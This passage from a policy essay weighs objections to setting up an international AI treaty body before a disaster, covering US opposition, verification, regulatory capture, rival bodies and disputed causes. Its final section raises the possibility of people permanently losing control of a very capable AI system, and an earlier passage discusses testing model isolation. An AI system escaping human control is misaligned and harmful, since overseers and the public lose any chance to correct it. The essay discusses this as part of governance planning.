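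Supporters of preparation reply that a disaster can change governments' minds, as Chernobyl did on notification of nuclear accidents. But even after Fukushima, the United States opposed the costlier Swiss amendment. An AI disaster is more likely to win American support for incident reporting than for limits on training or releasing models.

This objection is convincing against the idea that states could found a powerful AI agency in 2027. It is weaker against drafting texts, agreeing on terms and giving national institutes crisis powers, because other governments can do these without US consent. That work would be ready if the US position later changed.

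### The objection that AI is unlike nuclear power

Nuclear inspectors deal with reactors that cannot move and material they can weigh. AI models are software, which people can copy in minutes, and private companies own most of the leading ones. An inspector who confirms that a company has isolated one copy of a model cannot be sure that no other copy exists.

Private ownership by itself is a weaker objection. Companies also own most ships and airliners, which the IMO and ICAO regulate through governments. An AI treaty could similarly require each government to license or inspect its own companies. Notification rules do not depend on counting copies, although they require companies to tell their governments what has happened.

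Verification would remain harder than in aviation. Inspectors could check the large data centres where companies train advanced models more easily than the models themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues mention chips that could report where and how companies use them, but note that these chips do not yet exist at scale. An agency's inspectors might therefore have few tools at first.

AI also differs in how quickly it develops. The annex rule in the worked example takes 19 months to become binding, and by then companies may be testing very different systems. Negotiators left detailed standards out of the Convention on Nuclear Safety because of a similar worry. An AI annex could reduce the problem by requiring companies to achieve a result, such as isolation that an independent evaluator has failed to break, and leaving the method to guidance that experts can change quickly.

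### The risk of weak rules or capture

An agency founded before a disaster might adopt weak rules and then make them hard to replace. Governments could also cite the agency as proof that they had acted. Outdated standards can last for decades when a treaty is hard to amend, as in the ILO's Benzene Convention, which still contains an exposure limit from 1971.

Companies might also gain too much influence over the agency. They hold most of the information about what their systems can do and how those systems fail, and the agency would probably have to recruit from them. Its experts might then regard the industry's current practices as the highest reasonable standard.

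The agency's design can reduce both risks. Members could decide by vote instead of consensus, fund it through compulsory contributions and publish the results of its evaluations. An opt-out procedure would let them tighten a weak rule without writing a new treaty. These measures would not guarantee strict rules, since governments that want to protect their companies can vote against changes.

Weak early texts can also be useful, as the IAEA's guidelines were in 1986. An early AI agency would do more good by collecting incident reports and improving draft rules than by rushing to set detailed, untested limits.

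### The risk of rival bodies

China has WAICO, the United States belongs to the network of safety institutes, and Britain wants to work through the G20. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China as moving further apart. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, present China's AI diplomacy as a challenge to the United States. If American officials share that view, they will probably distrust any draft from a body China founded, even if its technical content is sound.

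Competing bodies could waste time after a disaster. Each might produce its own account of the cause and its own definition of an incident, and governments could support whichever body suited them. Companies might then face incompatible rules, or develop their systems in the countries with the weakest rules.

Rival bodies can still agree, as the UN's two competing groups on cybersecurity did when they endorsed the same voluntary norms. AI bodies could also share a reporting form and a set of definitions without merging. The United States and China could then exchange warnings directly while other countries used the same form through the UN or another organization. This would be less ambitious than a single agency, but it would leave fewer basic questions to settle after an accident.

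### A late disaster or a disputed cause

Preparing for a disaster helps only if governments can agree on what caused it. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from COVID-19 that crises are least likely to lead to new rules when their origins are disputed, experts have become politically divisive, or governments can blame one actor. An AI disaster could have all three features, especially if it looked like an attack.

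The uncertainty can begin with whether AI was involved. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, the government said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but it was still investigating. If the attack had hit several countries, some might have wanted new AI rules while others treated it as an ordinary crime.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations and shared public findings. Governments could go further and agree in advance that companies must keep records of what their agents did, and that a panel with both American and Chinese experts may examine those records. A company facing large compensation claims, or a government that had itself used the agent, would have much less reason to cooperate than OpenAI and Hugging Face had in July 2026.

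A more serious problem is that the first disaster large enough to change governments' minds might also be too large to recover from. Shipping and aviation rules improved over many accidents, and after each one governments were still able to write better rules. If people permanently lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get that chance, and an organization that could amend its rules in 19 months would be of little use. Guterres and Burnham want agreement before a disaster partly for this reason. Wilkinson and colleagues, who doubt that governments will agree beforehand, call their own plan for acting afterwards "explicitly second-best".
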